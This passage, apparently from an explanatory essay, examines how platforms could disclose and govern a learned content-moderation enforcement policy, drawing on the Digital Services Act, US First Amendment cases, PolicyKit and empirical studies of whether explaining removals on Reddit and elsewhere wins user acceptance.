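Published weights have similar problems. Bekavac and Mayer recount an earlier analysis of the 2023 release, in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. But the system multiplies that weight by a prediction of how likely each user is to reply, and the release omitted the models that make these predictions. Likewise, someone who knew that *w* was 18 in PRO, but not the predicted effects of each sanction, couldn't tell whether PRO would disable an account or give it a CAPTCHA. Weights also go out of date. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that platforms adjust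 them often, and that Twitter had already changed its published file once by the time of writing.

Outsiders can run X's Community Notes code on the data and compare the results with what X displayed, but for the main feed they can read the code without being able to reproduce a timeline. Ananny and Crawford's argument about understanding therefore applies more strongly to the main feed release. Their argument about power applies to both releases, since X alone decides whether to change either system.

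### Letting members change the rules

Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein (2020) built PolicyKit, software that addresses who holds power in an online community. They observe that most community platforms give a few administrators and moderators broad privileges, so a group that wants elections or juries has to run them by hand. PolicyKit lets members write such procedures as short programs, which it then carries out on the group's existing platform.

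In PolicyKit, an action is something a member wants to do, such as posting a message or renaming a channel, and a policy is a procedure that decides whether the action goes ahead. For example, a policy might send every new channel name to a random jury of three members. When someone tries to rename a channel, PolicyKit intercepts the attempt, collects the jurors' votes and makes the change only if they approve.

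PolicyKit also separates platform policies, which cover everyday activity, from constitution policies, which cover changes to the rules themselves. Zhang and colleagues take this division from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that successful communities let people affected by rules take part in modifying them. A new PolicyKit community starts with one constitution policy, which requires a majority vote for any change to the rules. Members can use that vote to replace majority rule with something else.

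To apply this to a learned enforcement policy, a community would have to decide which changes need a vote. Members couldn't vote every night on whether *w* should go from 15 to 18, but they could vote on the budget, the list of sanctions, and upper and lower limits for *w*. They could also require the controller to stop at a limit until they had voted again. PolicyKit can run policies that call outside services, so in principle a community could use someone else's classifier and keep these decisions for itself. Zhang and colleagues did not test this with a system that learns.

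An existing administrator must install PolicyKit and grant it permission to act, so members gain power only if somebody who already has it agrees. Policies are written in Python, which gives members who can program an advantage. In *Modular Politics*, Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues (2021) propose a common standard so that communities could borrow and combine governance procedures across platforms. They accept that people could use the same tools to build oppressive regimes, but suspect that flexible tools would produce more accountability overall than today's administrator controls. They present this as still to be tested.

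### What the two sides agree on

Supporters and critics of disclosure agree that an operator has not done its duty if it releases files that nobody can interpret. Lazar requires explanations that reasonably competent members can use to judge the people in charge, and Ananny and Crawford object to disclosure that leaves people unable to understand what they see. Both sides also need information that stays current as the system changes, which is why Gilbert and colleagues emphasize the changelog.

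Both sides also agree that seeing and changing depend on each other. Members can't sensibly vote on a budget that the operator keeps secret, and PolicyKit works only because the rules are written where members can propose amendments. On the other side, Gilbert and colleagues want stakeholders to be able to contest decisions, and Abiri argues that good procedures can't make up for rules the public had no part in making.

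People still disagree about how valuable openness is when the operator keeps all the control. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's work on Community Notes supports the case for disclosure, since public data let outsiders identify a weakness in the design and argue about it with evidence. Ananny and Crawford's supporters can point out that X was still free to ignore those outsiders.

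## Reasons for each person sanctioned, or audits of the whole system

X can ignore researchers who criticise Community Notes because it doesn't owe them an answer. Rights groups and lawmakers have tried to give outsiders stronger claims on platforms. Some want the operator to give anyone who loses a post or an account notice, reasons and an appeal. Others want audits of the operator's software design, thresholds and priorities, because they think these choices settle most cases before anyone can appeal. European law now requires some of both, so we can ask who would find out about a single change in a learned enforcement policy.

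### The case for notice, reasons and appeal

Rights organisations and academics launched *The Santa Clara Principles* in 2018 to set out what platforms owe the people they sanction. Fourteen organisations, including Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote the current version in 2020 and 2021. The principles are only recommendations, though twelve major companies, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, have endorsed them.

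Under the principles, a company that removes or demotes a post or suspends an account tells the user which clause they broke and how it detected the violation. The user can appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision, add new information and get a reasoned answer. Companies may make exceptions, such as for spam, phishing and malware, if their published rules say so.

Appeals can catch mistakes that the operator would never find in its own data. Suppose an organiser opens 3,000 profiles in a day to invite people to a local vote, and a classifier flags her as a scraper. She can explain why in two sentences. An appeal can also restore her account within a week, while an audit might not help people like her until the following year.

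Supporters of individual rights also accept oversight of the system. *The Santa Clara Principles* ask companies to report, ideally every quarter, the key criteria their automated tools use and how accurate those tools are, including changes over time and differences between languages. The principles encourage companies to allow outside audits but don't require them.

### Douek's case for looking upstream

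The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks this emphasis on individual cases is a mistake. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that correcting individual errors can't govern a system this large and changeable. She thinks the important decisions come before any individual case, so it is misleading and incomplete to picture moderation as most people do, as a kind of court in which moderators apply written rules to one post after another. If moderation worked that way, the remedy for bad decisions would be better review of each one. Douek instead wants lawmakers to regulate how platforms make the earlier decisions.

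A review of her draft in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes her as drawing on administrative law instead of on courts. One of her remedies is to separate moderation staff from departments with conflicting motives. In a system like PRO, this might mean that the people responsible for user growth couldn't set the budget for lost activity.

PRO fits her argument well. The operator sets the budgets and the controller sets *w* before the system flags an account. An appeal can show that the account's owner isn't a bot, but the reviewer has no reason to ask whether *w* was too low. If a platform suspends 100,000 accounts and one in ten is a false alarm, 10,000 innocent owners are suspended. If 5 per cent of them appeal and all win, 500 get their accounts back and 9,500 don't. The next day the system applies the same weights to a new set of accounts.

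Stated reasons can also omit the rule that decided the case. Roth (2023), in *Content Moderation's Legalism Problem*, describes an example from his time as Twitter's head of site integrity. Twitter's public policy banned abusive behaviour, but moderators applied a "three-insult rule", one of hundreds of internal guidelines, and acted only if a user had made several mild insults. In 2019 they had to decide whether a three-word insult aimed at President Trump counted as three insults or one. They left the post up, partly on grammatical grounds. A notice citing the abuse policy would have named the right clause but omitted the three-insult rule. A learned policy widens this gap between the stated reason and the working rule, because the working rule consists of predictions and weights that even the moderators cannot state.

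### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) combines the two approaches. It has applied in full since February 2024. Its duties grow with the size of the service and are heaviest for "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these platforms together with national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators.

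| Article | Who receives it | What the operator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Everyone | Terms describing its moderation policies, procedures, measures and tools, including algorithmic decision-making and human review |
| 14(2) | Users | Notice of any significant change to the terms |
| 15 | Everyone, at least once a year | Counts of restrictions by type; for automated tools, their purposes, indicators of accuracy, possible error rate and safeguards |
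| 17 | The sanctioned user | A statement of reasons |
| 20 | The sanctioned user, and people who reported content | A free complaints process, open for at least six months |
| 24(5) | Everyone, through a Commission database | Its statements of reasons, without personal data |
| 34 | The Commission and the national regulator, on request | Documents behind its yearly assessment of systemic risks, which must consider its moderation systems |
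| 37 | An independent auditor, every year | Access to all relevant data and premises |
| 40(1) and (3) | The Commission and the national regulator, on request | Data needed to check compliance; an explanation of how its algorithmic systems work and how it tests them |
| 40(4) | Vetted researchers, through the national regulator | Data for research on systemic risks and on how well the platform reduces them |

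Articles 34, 37 and 40 apply only to very large services. Most of the smallest companies are exempt from the yearly reports, the complaints process and the database, but they must still give users their terms and the statement of reasons.

The statement of reasons must state the restriction and its duration, the facts and circumstances the operator relied on, any use of automated tools, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to challenge the decision. If the user complains, Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the answer, so software can't decide the complaint alone. A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. That body normally decides within 90 days, but the platform doesn't have to accept its decision.

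Auditors check whether the platform has met its duties under the Act and give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the platform has a month to adopt a report on what it will do, and must justify any recommendation it rejects. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and publish their results free of charge.

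### Who would learn that a weight had changed

Suppose, as in the invented example, that the controller raises *w*, the weight on harm to users, from 15 to 18 on the night before 14 April. The system disables an account on 13 April and gives an identical one a CAPTCHA on 14 April. Suppose also that the operator is a very large platform that suspects both owners of posting spam.

The owner of the disabled account might not receive any explanation. Article 17 doesn't require a statement when the material is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which covers much of what people call spam. As worded, the exemption can't apply to someone who posted no such content, but the operator decides whether to send the statement, and it has already mistaken her posts for spam. The exemption may so keep reasons from the people who have the best grounds for appeal.

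If she does get a statement, it is unclear whether it has to mention *w*. She could argue that the weight was one of the "circumstances relied on", and that Article 17(4) requires reasons to be as specific as reasonably possible. The operator could reply that the Act's examples of such circumstances concern the case itself, such as whether someone reported the post. Even if she won this argument, her statement would give the weight for 13 April but not the change that night. The owner of the second account probably wouldn't get a statement, because a CAPTCHA isn't on Article 17's list of restrictions, though a court could decide that it suspends part of the service.

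She has a better chance with her complaint. Article 20(4) requires the operator to reverse a measure when the complainant's conduct doesn't warrant it, and Article 14(4) requires proportionate enforcement. She could argue that her conduct deserved a CAPTCHA at most. She might learn from the platform's terms that CAPTCHAs exist, but she wouldn't be told that an identical account got one the next day. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* concludes that Article 14 could, in principle, bring fundamental rights into disputes between platforms and users. It is an open question how far that would limit a formula in which proportionality is only one of several weighted terms.

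An ordinary member would have even less to go on. An operator could plausibly satisfy Article 14(1) by stating that software chooses among several measures. Since the terms wouldn't mention *w*, changing it wouldn't change the terms or require notice under Article 14(2). This gives operators a reason to write vague terms, because a company that published a range for *w* in its terms would have to announce any significant change to that range.

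Article 27 of the Act requires platforms to publish the most significant criteria their recommender systems use to choose and order what people see, and the reasons for the relative importance of those criteria. The Act has no matching duty for software that chooses sanctions. A member could argue that Article 27 covers demoted posts, because demotion changes the order of a feed, but this wouldn't help with suspended accounts.

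The yearly report would blur the change. In the invented change record, the share of flagged accounts that the system disabled was to fall from 31 to 24 per cent. If it did so on 14 April and stayed there, and the number of flagged accounts was the same every day, the average for the year would be

(103 × 31 + 262 × 24) ÷ 365 ≈ 26 per cent,

which is not the true figure for any day of the year. The error rate in the report wouldn't help either. A classifier's error rate would stay the same however far *w* moved, and a rate for the choice of sanction would be hard to define, since nobody can label the right one.

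If the operator had sent statements for its suspensions, the Commission's public database might show that suspensions had dropped, but like Lemmy's public log, it wouldn't show why.

An auditor could see the change, since Article 37 gives auditors access to all relevant data. But the auditor's job is to check compliance, and the Act sets no rule for the weight *w*. The auditor would need to suspect that the weight made enforcement disporportionate, or that the risk assessment had ignored it. They might not start looking until months later. None of the articles in the table expressly requires the operator to keep a history of its weights. If the operator hadn't kept one, the auditor could only explain in the report why they couldn't audit that part.

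Regulators have the most direct route. They can ask the platform to explain the logic of its system under Article 40(3) and to provide the data behind it under Article 40(1), but they have to know there is something to ask about. The yearly risk assessment might alert them. Platforms must also carry one out before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. Launching PRO might require an assessment, but a nightly adjustment almost certainly wouldn't.

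A vetted researcher would have to tie the request to a systemic risk, such as harm to freedom of expression. The platform then has 15 days to object that the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and it would probably make both objections about *w*. A platform that objects must offer an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide. If the researcher got the data, the public could eventually read the results.

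A company that followed the Santa Clara Principles would do slightly better for ordinary members. It would report every quarter instead of every year, and *w* could reasonably count as one of the "key criteria" its software uses. Its notices would also cover any enforcement action for breaking the rules, which might include a CAPTCHA. But it would only have to report changes in accuracy over time, not changes in objectives.

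It is also unclear whether Article 17 covers account suspensions for scraping, which Meta used PRO against. The article applies when an operator imposes a restriction because *information provided by the user* is illegal or breaks the terms. A scraper copies other people's information and may post nothing, so on a narrow reading, suspending the account doesn't require a statement of reasons. However, Article 17 lists account suspensions and applies "regardless of why or how" the operator imposed them, though that phrase comes in a sentence about when the statement is due. On the narrow reading, the best-documented learned enforcement policy falls largely outside the half of the Act that deals with individual cases.

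### Cost, averages and secrecy

Operators usually object that giving individual reasons costs too much. According to Roth, Meta acted on nearly 2.2 billion accounts and pieces of content in the first quarter of 2023. Spending one minute explaining each action would take about 37 million hours, or roughly 73,000 people working full-time for the quarter. In practice, software writes the notices, and staff are needed only for the much smaller number of complaints. A system like PRO already has the account's features, the model's predictions and the weights when it acts, so adding them to a notice need not be expensive. It is harder to make such a notice understandable and keep it from helping abusers.

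Appeals can also improve the system, which weakens Douek's contrast. An operator could count successful appeals as another downside of enforcement, with its own weight and limit, much as PRO counted bug reports. The policy would then learn to avoid sanctions that people successfully challenge. This would work badly if few people appealed, as PRO's poor predictions of bug reports suggest, and it would favour people who know how to complain.

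In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), the legal scholar Kate Klonick objects to the contrast itself, replying to Douek that calling some things "systemic" and others not isn't enough to make an analysis systematic. Her point applies to the "power users" among Meta's false alarms. Each wrongful sanction is an individual case, but a hundred complaints from similar people reveal a fault in the design. Suppose one flagged account in 10,000 belongs to a power user. An auditor who draws 1,000 flagged accounts at random has less than a one in ten chance of finding any power users, and would do better to start with the complaints.

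Roth suggests that platforms appoint a public editor, as some newspapers have, which would be something between an appeal and an audit. He thinks detailed rules and formal notices have failed to win people's trust. The editor would discuss difficult decisions with users as they arise, and would have a mandate to act on what users say or explain why the company disagrees. For a learned policy, the editor could tell members in April that enforcement had become milder and ask whether they agreed. The company would still employ the editor, though, and could ignore the answers.

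Unlike notices, the findings of auditors and regulators may never reach the people the system governs. When the Commission fined X in December 2025, it issued a press release but not the decision. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the public could read the decision only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January. The Commission presumes that the evidence it collects is confidential. Alaphilippe (2026) reports in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X but the EU Is Afraid to Call It a Win* that when his organisation, EU DisinfoLab, asked why the decision remained unpublished, the Commission cited companies' commercial interests and said that publication might make them less willing to cooperate. A regulator could therefore learn everything about a platform's weights and tell its users very little. That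 would not satisfy Lazar's argument, which requires that members themselves be able to judge the people in charge.

### Compelled explanations in American courts

In the United States, the dispute is about whether the government may demand explanations at all. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it, and courts have applied the limit on compelled speech to both individual reasons and system-level reports.

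In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that required large platforms to explain removals to affected users. Florida demanded a thorough rationale for each removal and allowed damages of up to $100,000 per claim. A federal appeals court blocked that requirement as too burdensome, noting that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in a single quarter. Another appeals court upheld the Texas requirement, reasoning that the platforms already explained some removals and only had to extend the practice.

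In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside the rulings on both laws because neither lower court had considered the full range of services and activities the laws covered. It told the lower courts to ask whether the explanation duties unduly burden the platforms' own expression. This test comes from a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, which allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial information about a service unless the requirement is unjustified or too burdensome. The practical burden of giving individual reasons is therefore also relevant to whether the duty is constitutional.

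*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a duty to report on a whole moderation system. A California law required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how their terms defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and on how they enforced those terms. A federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny, a test that is hard for the state to pass, because these parts of the law made companies state opinions on controversial subjects. It held that they probably violated the First Amendment. In a settlement in February 2025, California agreed not to enforce them.

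A duty to publish *w* would raise a new question about whether the weight is factual information that the government may require or an editorial opinion. It looks factual because it is a number that an operator can report without defining hate speech. But it also reflects a choice between harms, which a company could call an editorial opinion. In her separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Barrett raised the related question of whether a platform that lets AI decide what counts as hateful has made a human choice that the First Amendment protects. If it has not, operators of learned policies would have a weaker objection to disclosure than operators who write their rules by hand. The Court has not settled this.

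### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The Commission's early penalties under the Digital Services Act concerned other duties. It first fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to public data. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment. In *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*, Jahangir (2026) sees the second fine as part of a broader shift towards examining how platforms assess their own risks, an approach closer to Douek's. In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to improve. The plan includes examining the limits of the company's content moderation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

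At least one case has involved individual rights. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram made it hard for users to challenge moderation decisions effectively, and that Meta and TikTok made it too difficult for researchers to get data. Meta disagreed, and TikTok replied that the Act's transparency duties conflict with EU privacy law, as Castanet's *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules* reports.

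Progress elsewhere has been slow. Scott (2026) writes in *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude* that Poland, the Czech Republic and France were among the countries that took too long to give their regulators the necessary powers, and that the out-of-court dispute bodies had not yet had much effect by February 2026. He expects a review of the Act in 2027, which the US administration hopes to use to weaken the law.

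On 3 December 2026 the Commission accused Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements, including those from fake accounts. These findings are also preliminary, and *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that Meta can defend itself before a final decision. A platform under such pressure can respond by giving abuse more weight in its enforcement software, which would also disable more innocent people's accounts unless its predictions improved. The regulator could ask to see the new weights, but the Act wouldn't clearly entitle the people whose accounts were wrongly disabled to see them.

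## Does visible enforcement win acceptance?

An operator might show users more than the law requires if doing so made them easier to govern. Someone who understands why she lost her account may be less likely to leave, complain or break the same rule again. Practitioners tend to believe this. In design workshops for *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), 33 content moderation professionals agreed that good moderation is transparent and accountable, among other things. Their agreement is informed opinion, but showing whether openness changes what users think or do requires a test. Researchers have run several, mostly about the reasons for removing a single post.

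### What procedural justice research claims

The idea comes from research on police and courts. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with both for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He concluded that people obey largely because they think the authorities are legitimate, and that they judge legitimacy more by how the authorities treat them than by whether they get the result they want. According to this theory of procedural justice, people look for a decision-maker who is neutral, respects them and hears their side. A driver may accept a fine more readily from an officer who listened to her than from one who didn't.

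If the theory holds online, operators can gain from openness, because users can't credit an operator with neutrality they never see. PRO, a learned enforcement policy, uses a single formula that may seem neutral, but its random choices and the weight it gives to Meta's own costs may not, and users get no hearing before a sanction. An operator that disclosed all this might lose as much acceptance as it gained.

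Lazar's duty to explain doesn't depend on how people react, and would still hold if explanations made them angrier.

### Four meanings of acceptance

Studies of moderation often merge four outcomes. Trust is the expectation that the operator will decide well in future. Perceived fairness is a judgment about a decision or how the operator reached it. Compliance means breaking fewer rules afterwards, and continued participation means staying and posting. Perceived legitimacy, the belief that the enforcer has the right to decide and should be obeyed, overlaps with trust and perceived fairness.

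These outcomes can move in opposite directions. A user who quits in disgust never breaks another rule, so an operator that counts only violations would record her departure as a success. Another user may think the platform is unfair but stay because her friends are there.

### Telling people why moderators removed their post

Much of the field evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community under its own rules. Some moderators explain removals and others delete posts silently. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators removed one of their posts. About 24 per cent thought the removal was fair and 60 per cent thought it was unfair, yet 43 per cent said they were likely to post in the same community again. About 42 per cent hadn't noticed the removal until they received the survey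 invitation.

The researchers then estimated which circumstances were associated with which attitudes among users of similar age, education and experience on Reddit. The figures below are standardised regression coefficients, so a number further from zero means a stronger association. They come from separate models, so small differences between rows are unimportant.

| Circumstance | Thought the removal fair | Likely to post again |
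|---|---|---|
| Received an explanation | 0.384 | 0.088 |
| Expected the removal before posting | 0.334 | 0.083 |
| Noticed the removal | 0.265 | Not significant |
| Learned something new from the explanation | 0.200 | Not significant |
| Found the community's rules clear | 0.170 | 0.223 |
| Spent longer writing the post | −0.118 | −0.136 |
| Read the rules just before posting | −0.314 | Not significant |

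People who received explanations had a much stronger sense of fairness but were only slightly more willing to return. Whether a person or a bot sent the explanation made no significant difference to either.

In the last row, people who had read the rules were less likely to think the removal fair, the opposite of what the idea that published rules produce acceptance would suggest. The paper's abstract gives the opposite result. Jhaver and colleagues point out that some rules are subjective or hard to follow, and that some users complained of losing posts that followed the rules. Knowing the rules also helps people notice when moderators seem to depart from them.

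A second study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), looked at behaviour instead of attitudes. In a sample of 32 million Reddit posts, users who received explanations had lower odds of another removal later. Explanations from human moderators again had no significant advantage over those from bots. But users who received explanations also posted less afterwards, as *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) notes when comparing these results with its own. In the survey, by contrast, people who had received explanations said they were more likely to come back.

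Other work links explanation with compliance. Jhaver and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tyler and others that found users who were educated about a platform's rules in the week after a removal were less likely to post new violations. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, summarises research by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu on about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 communities. After a removal, users tended to break fewer rules and receive more upvotes, and both associations were stronger when moderators had given reasons or guidelines.

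### People who see someone else's explanation

Reddit moderators often explain publicly why they removed a post, at the top of the discussion under it. A removed post has one author but may have many readers, so the explanation's effect on bystanders could matter more than its effect on the author. The effect on bystanders is also closer to the effect a public change record would have, since most members who read such a record would not have had a post removed themselves.

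Jhaver and colleagues studied two very large communities, r/AskReddit and r/science. They collected the explanations that moderators posted in June 2022, 257 in r/AskReddit and 379 in r/science, and treated anyone who commented in those discussions as a bystander who had seen an explanation. They compared about 4,800 bystanders in each community with well over 100,000 other users whose earlier posting frequency, removals, votes and vocabulary were similar.

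Over the following six months, bystanders posted more than the comparison group, by 0.8 standard deviations on r/AskReddit and 1.1 on r/science. Comments also made up a larger share of what they posted, by about 19 and 22 percentage points respectively. The rate at which moderators removed their posts did not change significantly in either community. Shan and Qiu's results differ on compliance, since their users seemed to learn from other people's removals as well as their own.

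The rise in participation is probably exaggerated. People counted as bystanders only if they commented in June 2022, so all of them were active that month. Members of the comparison group only had to have posted in the previous six months, and some may have lost interest before June. Matching on past behaviour doesn't remove this difference. The researchers also couldn't tell who had read an explanation. They counted people who had commented before the moderator did as bystanders, because Reddit notifies users of later activity in a discussion and those people might have come back.

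Public explanations are also far from universal. Jhaver and colleagues had planned to include r/politics and r/technology, but found no removal explanations in either.

### Posting the rules in advance

A researcher can avoid such problems by randomly choosing who sees what. Matias (2019), in *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*, did this in r/science, which then had about 13 million subscribers. Over a month in 2016, he randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions would open with a short message. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the message welcomed readers, listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice, and said that 1,200 moderators encouraged respectful discussion.

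Without the message, a first-time commenter had a 52.5 per cent chance of complying, measured by whether moderators left the comment up. The message raised that chance by a little over 8 percentage points. It also increased newcomers' participation by 70 per cent on average. Fear of harassment may keep people out of online discussions, and visible rules could reassure them.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the surveys and logs. But the message also changed who took part, so some of the gain in compliance may come from attracting more considerate newcomers, and some from changing how people behaved once they arrived. The distinction matters for Tyler's theory, which is about how people respond to authority, though it may not matter to a moderator who wants a better discussion. The message also didn't necessarily reduce moderators' work. If both averages applied to a discussion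 that would otherwise draw 100 comments from newcomers, moderators would remove about 66 of 170 comments instead of about 48 of 100.

A general reminder to behave well seems to do less. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,081 participants in which people entering a simulated social media feed saw one of seven messages. Some described what other people do or approve of, and others appealed to empathy or reputation. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. Matias's newcomers, by contrast, were about to speak in a real community whose moderators would act on the stated rules.

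### Who sends the message and how they word it

Moderators who explain a removal also have to choose a sender and a wording. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million removal messages that Reddit moderators sent to 9.3 million users between January 2021 and December 2025. They distinguished three kinds of sender: bots, shared "modteam" accounts that don't reveal who is writing, and moderators' personal accounts.

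For each user they estimated the probability of two reactions. "Self-censorship" is a drop in posting steeper than 95 per cent of ordinary monthly changes, and "resistance" is an unusually high rate of further removals. They then defined compliance as the absence of both:

P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance)).

A user with a 10 per cent probability of self-censorship and a 5 per cent probability of resistance scores 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. The measure combines two of the four outcomes, so a user must both keep posting and stop breaking rules to score well.

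| | Bots | Shared accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 10.2 million | 0.56 million | 1.07 million |
| Share about account issues | 55% | 18% | 15% |
| Share about harmful or illegal content | 0.5% | 7% | 4% |
| Self-censorship compared with bots | – | +0.085 | +0.072 |
| Compliance compared with bots | – | −0.078 | −0.045 |

Users reacted best to bots. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an automated message feels like a rule being applied rather than a personal judgment, and that a shared account is the worst of the three because users can't tell whom to appeal to. If they are right, operators have less reason to hide that software made a decision.

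But bots handled easier cases. More than half of their messages concerned accounts that were too new, unverified or short of "karma", the score a user earns from other people's votes. These users can wait and try again. The bots' advantage persisted within each type of violation, which partly answers this objection, though it was small for formatting mistakes and larger for harmful content. Even within one type, moderators may leave clear cases to software and write personally about difficult ones, and Zhou and colleagues accept that their data can't establish cause.

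The effect of wording depended on the offence. Longer messages were associated with more resistance, and the link was several times stronger for harmful content or poor-quality posts than for account issues. Step-by-step reasoning was associated with less resistance to formatting rules but more resistance in account cases. The paper concludes that reasons help when a violation has a clear rule and the user can correct it. Few of these patterns were firm, since only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstance remained statistically significant after correction for testing so many at once.

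This is discouraging for systems like PRO, because a user can't correct an objective weight or a prediction about her account the way she can fix a badly formatted title. Every message in the data contained some explanation, so the study compares explanations with one another and doesn't measure the effect of omitting them.

### Letting people see that a machine decided

Several experiments have varied what people learn about an automated moderator. In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, Ozanne and colleagues (2022) had participants use a realistic simulation of a social network for two days. Participants saw moderated comments, and the site attributed the decision to other users, to an AI or to no one in particular. They trusted the decision less and thought the system less accountable when the site named an AI instead of other users, especially if the comment was ambiguous. Their fairness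 ratings didn't differ.

Gonçalves and colleagues (2023), in *Common sense or censorship*, asked 2,870 participants in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal to judge a deletion made by either a person or an algorithm. Some participants received a specific reason, some a link to the community guidelines and some nothing. They rated the algorithm as more transparent than the person, particularly when neither gave a reason. Participants who received the link thought the outcome less fair and trusted the moderator less than those who received nothing, so sending people to a long policy may be worse than giving no explanation.

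Telling people about a system is different from letting them influence it. *When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) tested both with 676 participants, who saw posts that a system had classified as hate speech or suicidal ideation, or had left alone. Some saw no explanation, some saw the words the system relied on, and others could also suggest changes to those words, which the paper calls interactive transparency. Being able to give feedback increased trust because people felt they had more control, which fits Tyler's emphasis on voice. However, the experiment was short, and participants never found out whether an operator would act on their feedback.

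Formal appeals have not worked as well. Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, asked people to contest an unfavourable moderation decision through different kinds of appeal. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made participants think the decision was fairer or more trustworthy, think the platform was more accountable, or feel more in control. Many also objected to automation, to inconsistency or to moderating such content in the first place, and, as Douek would expect, an appeal can't settle those complaints.

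Too much detail can also reduce trust. In a 2016 field experiment by René Kizilcec, *How Much Information?*, 103 students in an online course received grades that an algorithm had calculated from their classmates' marks. Some saw only the grade. Others also read how the algorithm corrected for biased or unreliable markers, and a third group got that explanation plus the original marks and the details of the calculation. Students whose grade was lower than they expected trusted the system less if they saw only the grade or got the full details, but not if they got the explanation alone. For students whose grade met their expectations, the amount of information made no difference to their trust.

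One possible reason is that the raw marks gave disappointed students something to dispute. If a classmate had given 90 and the algorithm returned 80, the student could see that she had lost 10 points. Publishing *w* might have the same effect on people who are wrongly flagged. Kizilcec's experiment was small, though, and each student had only a single grade to consider. Members of a community could read a detailed record over months, or rely on other members to read it for them.

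Players of the game *League of Legends* explain automatic penalties to one another. Kou and Gui (2020), in *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation*, studied a forum where players discussed the penalties they had received. Players asked what counted as toxic behaviour, how the AI system had reached its decision, and what they could do next. They worked out answers together when the company hadn't provided them. Their interest in how the system worked suggests some demand for information beyond the reason for one penalty, at least among players who discuss their penalties.

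### When people simply disagree with the decision

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan et al., 2022) makes the most direct case against Tyler's claim. Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly varied whether each was attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had made it.

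Evidence from Reddit supports the same conclusion. In the 2019 survey, people who had expected the removal were much more likely to think it fair. Expecting a removal isn't the same as agreeing with it, since a troll may expect a removal and resent it, but it is the closest thing to agreement in that survey. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (Weld, Leibmann and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to classify 1.89 million posts and comments in which members discussed their own moderators. In most types of community, a rise of 3 percentage points in the share of content that moderators removed was associated with a rise of 9 points in the share of these posts and comments that were negative. News communities were an exception, perhaps because their members want stricter rules. The model matched human judgments only 72 per cent of the time,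 so these are rough figures.

The severity of a sanction is also part of the outcome, and a learned policy can vary the severity from case to case. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) found, in an online experiment with 200 American Reddit and Twitter users, that participants considered restorative measures fairer for lawful posts that broke a platform's rules than for illegal posts. If PRO gives one person a CAPTCHA and disables another's account, an explanation is unlikely to make them feel equally well treated.

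None of this refutes Tyler. Pan's participants judged other people's posts and lost nothing, so they had little to judge by except their opinion of the post. Kizilcec's students had something at stake, and the explanation of the procedure helped the ones who were disappointed. Process and outcome also interact in communities that know their moderators. Weld and colleagues found that members' opinions improved most when the new moderators had been active in the community before and during their term. This suggests that a good process can make an unwelcome decision easier to accept but can't make up for a policy that most members oppose.

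### Who receives an explanation in the first place

Much of the favourable evidence compares people who received an explanation with people who didn't, and moderators decide who gets one. They may explain themselves to a confused newcomer, who would have behaved better afterwards anyway, and silently delete a spammer's posts. Surveys have a similar weakness, because someone who already respects the moderators may be more likely to notice and remember their message.

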